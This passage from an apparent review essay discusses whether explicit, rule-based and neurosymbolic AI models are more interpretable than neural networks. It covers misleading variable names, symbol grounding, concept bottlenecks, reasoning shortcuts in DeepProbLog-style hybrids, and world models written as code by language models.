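Shorter rules and trees are not always better. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) calls the evidence on size limited and conflicting. One study found a clear link between a tree's complexity and how hard it was to understand, but in another, experts found some explanations too short to fit their experience. For example, a doctor may reasonably distrust a diagnosis based on two symptoms when there are normally ten to consider.

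Following a model is also different from using it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that added up weighted features. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

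As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although they would have done better on ordinary apartments if they had.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms there were, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national average, gave the same result.

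The researchers suspected that the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, the difference returned, except among those who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These results fit the explanation well, but the third experiment cannot confirm it alone because it changed several things at once.

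The participants were not property experts, and the model was a formula, not a rule list. Doctors who use the same short list every day might do better, but the results count against the assumption that people will notice a model's mistakes just because they can see how it works. The pneumonia model had a similar flaw, rating patients with asthma as lower-risk, and a doctor concentrating on a patient might have missed it even with the formula on the screen.

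The formula did help the researchers, who designed the strange apartments by looking at the coefficients and seeing that the model would overprice extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. A readable model may therefore be most useful to someone who has time to examine it before anyone relies on it, while the person making the decision may benefit more from a warning about unusual cases.

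## Whether named variables mean what they say

The researchers who designed the strange apartments could see that the price model's weight of $350,000 was too high only because they knew it applied to bathrooms. That name was reliable because the variable counted the bathrooms in each apartment. Other variables are much more loosely connected to the things they are named after, and a programmer can choose a name that overstates what the variable measures.

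### Wishful names

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained that his fellow AI researchers would call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND and then credit the program with understanding. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implemented part of understanding (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*).

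Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of benchmarks, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. By 2021 the best programs had beaten the human score on that test, and news outlets reported in headlines that AI had outperformed people at understanding language. But the test covered only a narrow version of that skill, and programs could often get the answers from statistical shortcuts. The 2021 scores were therefore weak evidence that language models read well, though the models have become far better at it since.

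Facts in a knowledge base can also seem meaningful only because of the names used in them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* repeats McDermott's example of a semantic network in which a link records that happiness is a state of mind. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the link looks much less like knowledge. If all the names become random strings, nobody can tell what the program is about, and the program cannot restore the original names. By contrast, someone who has watched a beaver chew through a log can recognise another beaver even after forgetting the word.

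Ordinary words are a sensible choice for variable names because any large program that used names like G0034 would be very hard to maintain. McDermott objected to treating a variable's name as evidence of what the program does.

### Symbols defined by other symbols

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how a symbol could mean anything to the system that uses it. A symbolic program manipulates symbols purely by their shape. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language would keep looking up characters without ever learning what they mean.

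The three axioms about bacterial meningitis have the same problem. With different names, they could state that every sonnet is written by a poet, that every poet is a person and that anything written by a person is a human work. A reasoner would conclude that every sonnet is a human work by the same steps it used to classify bacterial meningitis as an infectious disease, so the structure of the axioms doesn't determine which subject they describe.

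The usual reply was that symbols acquire meaning once someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this left out the hard part, which is how to make that connection. To use the word "horse", a system needs a detector for the visual features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. With detectors for horses and stripes, it could recognise a zebra from the definition "a horse with stripes". Harnad suggested neural networks as a natural way to learn the detectors.

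That solution is awkward for anyone who wants an interpretable system. The definition of a zebra is easy to read, but whether it picks out zebras depends on two neural networks that are hard to interpret. Researchers have since measured how often the concepts in such combined systems fail to match their names.

Harnad was mainly interested in minds, and his standard is stricter than most users need. The ward rule works even though the program does not understand what a fever is, as long as whoever enters "fever" means the same thing by it as whoever wrote the rule.

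### A network without its labels

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth applied the complaint to graphical models in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). He took Pearl's network of season, sprinkler, rain and pavement as his example and argued as follows:

1. The mathematics ignores the labels. The same code could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.
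2. Replacing the labels with random strings therefore leaves the model unchanged, although it now looks much harder to understand.
3. Interpretability is about connecting the parts of a model to things in the world.
4. Interpreting a graphical model therefore means working out what each node stands for without relying on its label. This is essentially the same problem as working out what a neuron stands for, and we are no better at solving it.

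Wentworth added that we may be lucky that neural networks are winning. A node called "sprinkler" can make people think they understand it when they don't, whereas nobody makes that mistake with an unlabelled neuron.

The first two steps are correct, and the pavement network, with the probabilities used earlier, is an extreme case. If someone swaps the names "sprinkler" and "rain", and also swaps "wet season" and "dry season", every number in the tables stays the same. This is because rain depends on the wet season exactly as the sprinkler depends on the dry season, and both have the same effect on the pavement. Without the names, nobody could tell from the network which node represents rain.

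But a network in use also takes in data from outside. A sensor on the valve might report whether the sprinkler is on, and a calendar might supply the season. Doctors using MYCIN knew what to type when prompted for the result of a Gram stain, but they wouldn't have known if prompted for the value of G0034. The name of an observed variable records where its values come from, so deleting the name loses information. Anyone who doubts the name can check the sensor.

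The argument is much stronger for latent variables, which are inferred rather than observed directly. Suppose a program finds that fever, a fast pulse and a high white-cell count tend to occur together in hospital records, and adds a hidden yes-or-no variable to account for this. Someone names the variable "infection". Severe burns can cause all three signs too, so the variable may really track inflammation, the body's general response to injury. A researcher could not find this mistake by inspecting the network alone, and would have to compare the variable with confirmed infections and with burns, as one would to test a neuron.

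Step 3 defines interpretability too narrowly. Even with random names, a reader of the pavement graph can see that one variable affects another only through the two in between, and knows what the inference algorithm does with the tables. If researchers discovered that a neural network was performing Bayesian inference on a particular graph, they would regard it as a major advance, even if they could not name any of the nodes. With a Bayesian network, they know the graph and the inference method from the start. A neural network is also a graph whose arithmetic anyone can trace, but in most of its layers nearly every unit feeds every unit in the next, so the graph rules out very little about which units affect which.

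Finding what a variable means is a different task from checking it, though step 4 treats them as the same. If a node is labelled "tree", a researcher knows what to test. An unlabelled neuron could stand for anything, and most of the work may be thinking of the right hypothesis. Testing a hypothesis is about equally hard in both cases. Wentworth's warning applies to the labelled node, because people who trust the label may never run the test.

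A reader can sometimes find a wrong label without running a test. For example, a hand-written tree detector might look for a patch of green above a patch of brown. Anyone who reads it can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter. The reader discovers this flaw by understanding the detector, which is a reason to call it interpretable even if it doesn't really represent trees.

### How many parts, and who made them

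In a comment on Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with its main point but thought the title was too strong. If a probabilistic model needs five unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to understand. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, the probabilistic model may still be easier in some technical sense, but nobody will understand either. Byrnes suggested the milder claim that systems based on logic or probability can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

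Whether explicit models need fewer parameters is less clear. In another reply to the post, a commenter predicts that flexible probabilistic models will generally need about as many as neural networks do. The commenter makes exceptions for processes that people understand well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in a physics experiment, and for data so noisy that a simple model captures everything that can be learned from them. The three-rule lists for predicting reoffending fit the second exception.

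Parameters are also easier to understand when people design a model's parts to have particular meanings. In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues published a program that learns a handwritten character as a series of pen strokes. In 2019 Feras Saad and colleagues described one that models measurements over time by combining parts such as a linear trend and a repeating cycle. Both programs learn from data, but only by assembling parts that people chose in advance. The name "repeating cycle" cannot be wrong the way "infection" was, because the part's formula always produces a repeating pattern. But the formula does not show whether the cycle comes from the seasons or from a factory's working hours.

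Large hand-built models suggest that size alone doesn't necessarily prevent people from understanding a model. The Unity game engine, Pixar's image-rendering program RenderMan and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz are probably all too complicated for one person to understand fully, but an engineer can study how RenderMan treats reflected light without learning the rest of the program. Variable names in such software do sometimes become inaccurate. For example, a variable called "total price" may stop including tax after someone changes another file. Many ordinary bugs are of this kind, and programmers can usually find them because someone intended the variable to have a particular meaning and the surrounding code still reflects that intention.

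These examples do not answer Byrnes's worry, which concerns models that nobody designs part by part. People wrote the simulators from existing theories of mechanics, optics and disease, but nobody has a comparable theory of everything a general-purpose AI system needs to know. Byrnes expects that a probabilistic model with that much knowledge would have billions of unlabeled nodes and connections inferred from data. Another AI system could propose names for them, but many may have no good name. For example, English has no word for most of the useful hunches an experienced mathematician has about which trick will work on a problem.

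Explicit models can be useful even when they are not tiny. Evidence from simulators supports the claim that people can understand large models built by people, and evidence from Lake's and Saad's programs supports the same claim for learned models in narrow domains. Neither body of evidence covers a learned model of the whole world.

### Does the complexity come from the world?

Some defenders of neural networks go further than Wentworth and doubt that any easier alternative exists. They argue that history suggests intelligence needs a huge number of simple, connected units. Animals became more intelligent largely by growing more neurons, and birds and mammals did so separately. Engineers spent decades on specialised programs for translating text and recognising images, and neural networks then overtook those programs in a few years.

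If so, they argue, large tables of numbers are about the most convenient form such units could take. Researchers can read every weight in a neural network exactly, copy the network and run it again on the same input, none of which is possible with a brain. The remaining difficulty comes from the subject matter. A model that predicts human writing has to represent almost everything people write about, and any other model that predicted it equally well would be just as complicated.

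The history is weaker evidence than it looks. Evolution works by small changes to living tissue, so animals have legs rather than wheels, even though wheels are better on a road. Hand-written programs have also done well in some areas. For years the best chess programs scored positions using features that people had coded, and they beat every human player before neural networks replaced those features. But chess is a narrow domain, and no hand-written program has come close to today's language models at conversation.

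*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) provides some direct evidence on whether complexity comes only from the subject matter. It compared ordinary language models with models trained so that most of their weights were zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary ones that predicted text about equally well. Deleting just the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, which showed that the model depended on it.

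The subject matter was the same for both kinds of model, so the architecture must have caused the difference. But the tasks were simple, and useful levels of sparsity have made training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. The developers had focused on getting the method to work at all, so they may be able to reduce this inefficiency, though probably not eliminate it.

In one thought experiment, a very large team writes a chatbot in tidy program code, with a chess engine for chess, an algebra package for algebra and a long list of facts. If someone changed the entry "penguins live in Antarctica" to "penguins live in Canada", penguins would appear in the chatbot's poems about Canada. The program would contain as much knowledge as a neural network, but a reader would know where to look for each piece. Although the idea is coherent, nobody could write the program by hand, and no known search would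 find it. A common type of neural network can be converted into a decision tree that gives exactly the same answers, but the tree may be astronomically large, and a program that learns trees from data would never have found it.

Defenders of neural networks also compare their critics to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs of making sense of Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions. Johannes Kepler later found simple laws in those tables, so the planets' motion had seemed mysterious only because people did not yet understand it. The comparison is a good reason to keep studying neural networks but a poor reason to stop looking for alternatives, because engineers can choose how to build an AI system, while astronomers could not choose how the planets moved.

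The world probably sets a minimum on how complicated a capable model can be. The results on sparse models suggest that ordinary neural networks are well above that minimum, at least for simple tasks.

### Understanding the learner and what it has learned

Not everyone who hopes for understandable AI wants to understand every fact it knows. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, asks whether the human-written source code of such a system would include facts like "tires are usually black". If it did, the code would become too long for anyone to understand. There are many kinds of tire, some are not black, and even black ones don't look black when muddy. Byrnes cites Cyc as a warning. If the code left such facts out, it would have to define a learning algorithm that discovers them.

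A learning algorithm can be short and clear, but GPT-3 had a fairly simple one too, and that did not make its weights readable.

People may fully understand a simple rule and still be unable to predict its results. For example, one rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Mathematicians tried for more than 80 years to prove that repeating this rule always leads to 1.

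A learning algorithm could store a billion learned things in a format that people understand, which would be harder to read than a short list of facts but easier than a mass of weights. A reader of a huge learned Bayesian network might not know what node 48,213 stands for, but would know that it is a variable, which other variables it depends on directly, and how evidence changes its probability. Thane Ruthenis has proposed a way to look for world models with a structure that people could use. It is an open question whether such a format can hold everything a capable system needs.

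Others would accept an unreadable model of the world as long as the system's goals were readable. That would help, but the goals have to refer to variables in that model. If the goal is to keep a patient healthy, someone has to know which of the billion variables represents health. A variable named "health" could actually track whether the doctor has recorded any complaints.

### Taking the names away

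An experiment could settle much of this dispute. Researchers could train a Bayesian network with latent variables and a neural network on the same data until they were equally accurate, then remove all names from their parts. One group of people would look at when each part becomes active and write a short description of what it stands for. A second group would use the descriptions to predict when each part will be active on new cases. If Wentworth is right, the descriptions should work about equally well for both models when the models are the same size. If his critics are right, they should work better for the Bayesian network. Repeating the test with increasingly large models would show whether any advantage survives, which Byrnes doubts.

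The subject would have to be unfamiliar, because anyone who has taken a course on Bayesian networks, and any language model, will guess "sprinkler" and "rain" from the shape of Pearl's graph alone. The same caution applies to the model that Marie-Anne Lachaux and colleagues trained in 2021 to restore missing names in computer code. A recovered name shows what programmers usually call such a variable, but the variable may not do what its name suggests.

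For models that generate data, readers could also change a latent variable and see how the output changes. If increasing the "beard" variable in a model of faces also makes the faces older, the name is at least incomplete.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports a related test on single weights, which nobody had labelled in advance. The test covered a sparse model trained on program code, a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. The researchers could recover a meaning for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary ones. This suggests that a model's structure affects how hard it is to find the meaning of its unlabelled parts. All the models were neural networks, though, so the result doesn't show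 how a learned Bayesian network would compare.

A different experiment would measure the danger that worried McDermott and Wentworth. Researchers could give people an explicit model in which a few latent variables have plausible but wrong names, and count how many people notice the errors before relying on the model. A control group would get the same model with random strings as names. If the control group made fewer serious mistakes, the names would be doing more harm than good.

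## Neural networks joined to symbolic reasoning

In many neurosymbolic systems, a neural network turns a raw input, such as an image, into probabilities for a list of named concepts, and explicit rules compute the answer from those concepts. Harnad suggested this division of work for recognising zebras.

The training data usually include the right answers but not labels for the concepts, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The concepts are therefore latent variables that are named before training, and the network can learn any meaning for them that leads to the right answers. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, warn that people are likely to trust these names, since a symbol in an ordinary logic program means whatever the programmer intended.

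### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard example comes from *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a programming language whose rules can call a neural network. The program takes images of two handwritten digits, and its only rule is that the total is the sum of the digits. One network reads each image separately and gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The training examples are labelled with the total but not the individual digits.

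Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, and the half-trained network gives these probabilities:

| Digit | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 |

To find the probability of a total y, the program adds up every pair of digits with that total:

P(total = y) = Σ P(first = a) × P(second = b), over all pairs with a + b = y

For a total of 8, the pair (3, 5) contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the pair (5, 3) contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The pair (8, 0) contributes nothing, because the network gives the second image no chance of being a 0. The probability that the total is 8 is therefore 0.42.

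The training example gives the total as 8, so training should raise the probability of that total, currently 0.42. Given this total, the pair (3, 5) has a probability of 0.30/0.42, or 71%, and (5, 3) has the other 29%. The error signal passes back through the sum and pushes the network's probabilities that the first image is a 3, 5 or 8 from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 towards 0.71, 0.29 and 0. The network learns that the first image is not an 8 and is probably a 3, although nobody labelled it. Other pairs with other totals narrow down the remaining possibilities.

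DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate than an ordinary network that had to choose among the 19 possible totals. With a small change to the program, it could also add three-digit numbers after training only on single digits, though less accurately because errors in reading the digits accumulate. In another test, the program contained a sorting method and the network had to learn when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of four numbers, DeepProbLog sorted lists of 64 perfectly, while an earlier hybrid got 21% right.

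The sum takes the most computation. Two digits have 100 combinations, but two three-digit numbers have a million. DeepProbLog often keeps the sum manageable by compiling the rules into a diagram, as Shih and colleagues did with Bayesian networks, though the diagram can still become too large.

### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts and label them in the training data, but experts don't write any rules. A network learns to predict the concepts, and a second, usually simple, model learns to compute the answer from the concept scores alone.

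Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name "concept bottleneck model" in 2020 and tested the idea on two tasks. The first task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-point scale, using concepts such as bone spurs. The bottleneck model's typical error was 0.42, slightly better than the 0.44 of an ordinary network. The second task was to identify 200 species of bird from attributes such as wing colour. The best bottleneck model was wrong 20% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

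The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept. If a doctor sees that the model has missed a bone spur, she can change the bone spur score and the model will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. This result assumes perfect corrections, but real doctors would sometimes be wrong and would have to notice which concepts needed correcting.

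Corrections work less well if the scores carry information beyond what their names describe, a problem known as leakage. A score is a number between 0 and 1, so a model can learn that 0.91 for "red wings" usually means one species and 0.94 another. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with a network that gave only two scores, for "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". A second model could use these scores to predict well above chance whether any other digit was odd or even, although both answers should be no for all of those digits.

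Leakage makes a bottleneck model's accuracy look like evidence that the named concepts are sufficient when they are not. It also means that accurately correcting a concept score can make the prediction worse, because changing 0.91 to 1 erases the extra information encoded in the score. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents this leakage, but the model then loses accuracy if the list of concepts omits something the task requires.

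### Concept bottlenecks in language models

No practical list of concepts fully determines the next word, so a model that writes text almost always has to use information the list leaves out. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Chung-En Sun and colleagues built text classifiers that relied on concept scores alone and were about as accurate as ordinary ones. To generate text, they had to add a second group of unnamed neurons, and they trained the model to keep information about the named concepts out of that group. Users could then steer the text by changing the named neurons.

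In 2025, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues did something similar with protein-generating models of up to 3 billion parameters. Changing a concept's value shifted the corresponding property of the protein three times as much as other methods did, and the models predicted sequences about as well as ordinary models did. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a general language model with about 33,000 concepts named in advance, about 100,000 more discovered during training, and a remainder that belongs to no concept.

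These results are good evidence that a bottleneck need not ruin a language model and that people can use named concepts to control it. They are weaker evidence that people can understand the model through those concepts. If turning up "politeness" makes the text more polite, the concept affects politeness, but the unnamed parts may affect it too. Someone also has to work out what the discovered concepts mean.

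### Every answer right and every concept wrong

The concepts can be wrong even if nothing leaks. Suppose a system sees two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and has to compute their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The network has learned to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| Digits in the images | Digits the network reads | Answer from the rule | Right answer |
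|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a reasoning shortcut. More data cannot help, because the table already contains every case. Training rewards only right answers, so it does not favor the correct reading over the swapped one.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let g be the true concepts, α(g) the concepts the network reads, and β the rules. The network gets every training answer right if

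β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Every α that satisfies this is a shortcut, except the one that reads all concepts correctly. In the exclusive-or task, a network that looks at both images together can read each of the four inputs as either of the two pairs that give the right answer. There are therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible α, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network has to read each image separately and in the same way, the only shortcut left is the swap in the table.

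Adding digits is less prone to shortcuts, in which a network misreads the digits but still gets the right totals. If the training data contain every pair of digits, each digit is sometimes added to itself, and 3 + 3 comes to 6 only if the network reads the digit as a 3. A network that reads each image separately then has no shortcut. But if the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both totals right. Including the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct readings. The first example determines the 5, the 5 determines the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2.

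Shortcuts therefore depend on whether the rules give the same answer for different concepts, which combinations appear in the data, what training rewards, and which readings the network can learn. For DeepProbLog and similar systems, if the count is zero and the network fits the training answers perfectly, its concepts are guaranteed to be correct on such data. This assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the rules are right.

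Checking for shortcuts before training is possible but can be slow. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program that counts them, exactly for small tasks and approximately for larger ones. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, and that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. It also shows that quickly checking whether any two concept values can be swapped is not enough, because three or more values may still be able to rotate even when no two can be swapped.

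### How often shortcuts occur

A shortcut that could exist need not occur. To measure how often it does, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of hybrid until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each. On exclusive-or with three digits, every model had learned a shortcut. On digit addition with all pairs in the data, between 83% and 100% had. When the networks read each digit separately, none did. (With three digits, swapping 0 and 1 everywhere changes the answer, so the swap that fools the two-digit version fails.)

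Reading each digit separately was not enough for DeepProbLog to learn the digits correctly when the training data left out most pairs. When trained on 16 of the 100 pairs, each made of two even or two odd digits, it had an F1 score of 0.85 out of 1 for totals but only 0.001 for individual digits.

The most realistic test used dashcam photographs. The system had to use 21 concepts, such as red lights and pedestrians, to decide which of four actions were safe. DeepProbLog scored 0.714 for actions but only 0.394 for concepts. Training it on concept labels as well raised the concept score to 0.605 and lowered the action score to 0.682. A type of concept bottleneck model, which had concept labels but no traffic rules, scored 0.708 for actions and 0.621 for concepts. The rules did little for accuracy here, and they helped the system learn concepts much less than concept labels did.

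Researchers chose many of these tasks because shortcuts were possible, so the rates are weak evidence of how common the problem is in real applications. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their overview that this is hard to estimate.

### Remedies and what they cost

Each remedy changes one of the four conditions:

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | All shortcuts, if the labels cover enough cases | Expensive; in the worst case, every combination needs labels |
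| Train on several tasks | Shortcuts that fail on any of the tasks | Needs answers for each task, and a good set of tasks may be hard to find |
| Add rules | Confusions that the new rules exclude | Needs an expert; the rules of addition cannot be changed |
| Read objects separately | Confusions between one object and another | Works only if the system can isolate the objects |
| Rebuild the image from the concepts | Merging two concepts into one | Needs another network; does not prevent swaps |
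| Encourage the network to use all concepts | No guarantee | Cheap |

Combining remedies can work much better than using one alone. On the 16 digit pairs, DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.001 with labels for some of the digits. Adding both image reconstruction and a reward for using all concepts raised it to 0.96. But another hybrid reached only 0.47 with the same combination, so a combination that works for one system may fail for another.

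Training on two tasks also worked well in a small experiment. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0 when it learned only sums and 0.38 when it learned only products, but 0.998 when it learned both. The sum and product of two numbers determine the numbers but not their order.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tries to reduce the labelling needed. The network compares each input with prototypes, which are a few labelled examples of each concept. This greatly reduces the number of shortcuts, provided the network represents each concept as a separate cluster. That is plausible for digits but less so for concepts that overlap or have no typical appearance.

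If some shortcuts remain, the system can at least show which concepts are doubtful. One method, BEARS, trains five to ten networks to find different concepts that all give the right answers. Some networks may read pedestrians as red lights and others may read red lights as pedestrians, but they will agree about green lights. People can then distrust the concepts on which the networks disagree and label those first.

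A single network often cannot represent this uncertainty. Given a 1 and a 0 in the exclusive-or task, it should assign probability one half to each of (1, 0) and (0, 1). But most hybrids treat concepts as independent, so giving each digit an even chance of being 1 also gives probability one quarter to (1, 1), which leads to the wrong answer. Training therefore favours a confident choice, even if it is wrong.

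Another proposal is to let people query the network in logic and then train it on their corrections. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* predicts that this will reduce shortcuts. It could, if people compare the network's concepts with actual images. Checking only how well the network satisfies the rules would not be enough, since a network with a shortcut satisfies them too.

### What the rules guarantee

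DeepProbLog assigns zero probability to any answer that contradicts the rules given the concepts, even on inputs unlike the training data. Some other hybrids don't guarantee this. The semantic loss, for example, uses the rules only during training, when it penalises the network for breaking them. This makes predictions faster, but the network may break the rules on a new input.

Even the stronger guarantee covers only the step from concepts to answer. A car can obey "stop for pedestrians" perfectly and still hit someone it has not recognised as a pedestrian. A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will stop for them, but its trace will give a red light as the reason, which is accurate about the computation but wrong about what was in the street. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

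Bortolotti and colleagues tested this ambulance scenario in simulated traffic. The scores are again F1:

| System | Actions, normal rules | Concepts | Actions, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

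Logic Tensor Networks are hybrids that allow a statement to be partly true. CLIP is a neural network already trained on a huge collection of captioned images. The concept bottleneck model had some concept labels, which explains its higher concept score, but a weighted sum of concepts seems to have been too simple for the traffic rules. For the last two systems, the researchers had to extract the concepts from inside the network, which adds errors.

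The two hybrids with explicit rules handled the change much better than the ordinary network. The network using CLIP did better still, without any explicit rules. In this test, training on many more images helped more than explicit rules did. Such training may also reduce shortcuts, because matching images to captions requires distinguishing many ordinary things. But in 2025 researchers were still finding that models trained on images and text misidentified some basic visual concepts.

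The wider literature doesn't show clearly how much hybrids gain. Stan and colleagues found studies reporting that hybrids learned from fewer examples and reasoned in ways people could trace. However, the studies measured success in different ways and seldom tested the explanations on people.

Hybrids have had clearer successes where the input already consists of symbols. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. A language model suggested extra points and lines, and a symbolic program derived what followed from them. A bad suggestion wasted time but could not make a proof invalid. People had already translated each problem into a formal language, so the network did not have to interpret a picture.

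## World models and knowledge bases written by AI

People wrote the geometry rules that AlphaGeometry reasons with. Writing such rules by hand has been a major part of the work of building explicit models since MYCIN, and Cyc took 2,000 person-years. Language models can now write rules, programs and formal proofs far faster than experts can, which removes much of this labor but doesn't ensure that the results are true or readable.

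### Predicting a game with many small programs

A world model predicts what will happen in an environment, including the effects of actions. Neural networks can learn one, but they need a lot of data and can still make strange mistakes. One model trained on almost 100 hours of a game sometimes predicted that the player would walk through a wall.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write the world model as program code instead. They used two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In the second, the player climbs ladders and avoids skulls to reach a key. The method has four steps:

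1. The researchers record less than a minute of play and turn it into text listing which objects touch, which button the player presses and what changes.
2. The language model suggests causes for each change, such as "touching a ladder sets the player's vertical speed to −4", and turns each one into a short Python program.
3. An optimisation procedure gives each program a weight, choosing the weights that make the recorded play most probable.
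4. The system deletes programs with a weight below 0.01, and repeats the process when it has new observations.

The surviving programs often overlap or disagree, so the system multiplies their predictions, raising each to the power of its weight:

P(outcome) ∝ p₁(outcome)^w₁ × p₂(outcome)^w₂ × …

Suppose the player stands on a platform and presses the jump button. Program A predicts a jump, and program B predicts that a player on a platform stays there. Each gives its own prediction a probability of 0.8 and the two other outcomes 0.1 each. If A has a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1, the scores are

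- jump: 0.8² × 0.1 = 0.064
- stay: 0.1² × 0.8 = 0.008
- fall: 0.1² × 0.1 = 0.001

Scaled to add up to one, these give an 88% chance of a jump. A program that doesn't concern vertical movement gives all three outcomes the same probability, so it doesn't affect the result.

A planner then used the world model to choose moves. WorldCoder, an earlier method that writes one program for the whole game, used the same planner. The reinforcement learning system learned by trial and error without a world model.

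| Method | Pong (own points minus opponent's) | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 20 million steps | +17.0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned quickly but still lost at Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, it was the only method to get the key, which it did in five of nine attempts. It also succeeded in four of nine attempts on a rearranged level, without a demonstration of it.

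PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines of code and predicted the next frame exactly in only 31% of random test frames. WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines, was right in 10%, and let the player fly around the map. PoE-World also learned a few hard constraints, such as that a player's feet must be level with the top of a conveyor belt. Removing these constraints hardly changed the accuracy of single predictions, but the planner got the key in only two of nine attempts without them. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is good enough for planning.

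The programs worked from a list of named objects and their positions, supplied by a separate tool, rather than from the screen image. The researchers had to repair that tool by hand for each game, which is why they tried only two. So people had already solved the grounding problem for every symbol in the model.

### Learning from one life

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, tried a more complicated game, in which the player gathers wood, makes tools and fights zombies that move partly at random. Their system, OneLife, gets a single episode of play and no score to aim for. A language model explores the game, and the system then writes "laws", each with a precondition and an effect. A law contributes to a prediction, and can have its weight changed by the result, only when its precondition holds. An unexpected zombie move therefore doesn't lower the weight of a law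 about making tools.

The researchers tested the model by mixing the game's true next state with states altered to break the rules, for example by giving the player a stone pickaxe without the required materials. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time. With the same laws, the figure was 10.8% using PoE-World's way of setting the weights and 13.0% using no fitted weights. Random ranking got 8.5%. OneLife won in 16 of 23 scenarios on a measure of how highly each method ranked the true state. Both methods used the same exploration and law-writer, so this comparison supports OneLife's weighting rather than its laws.

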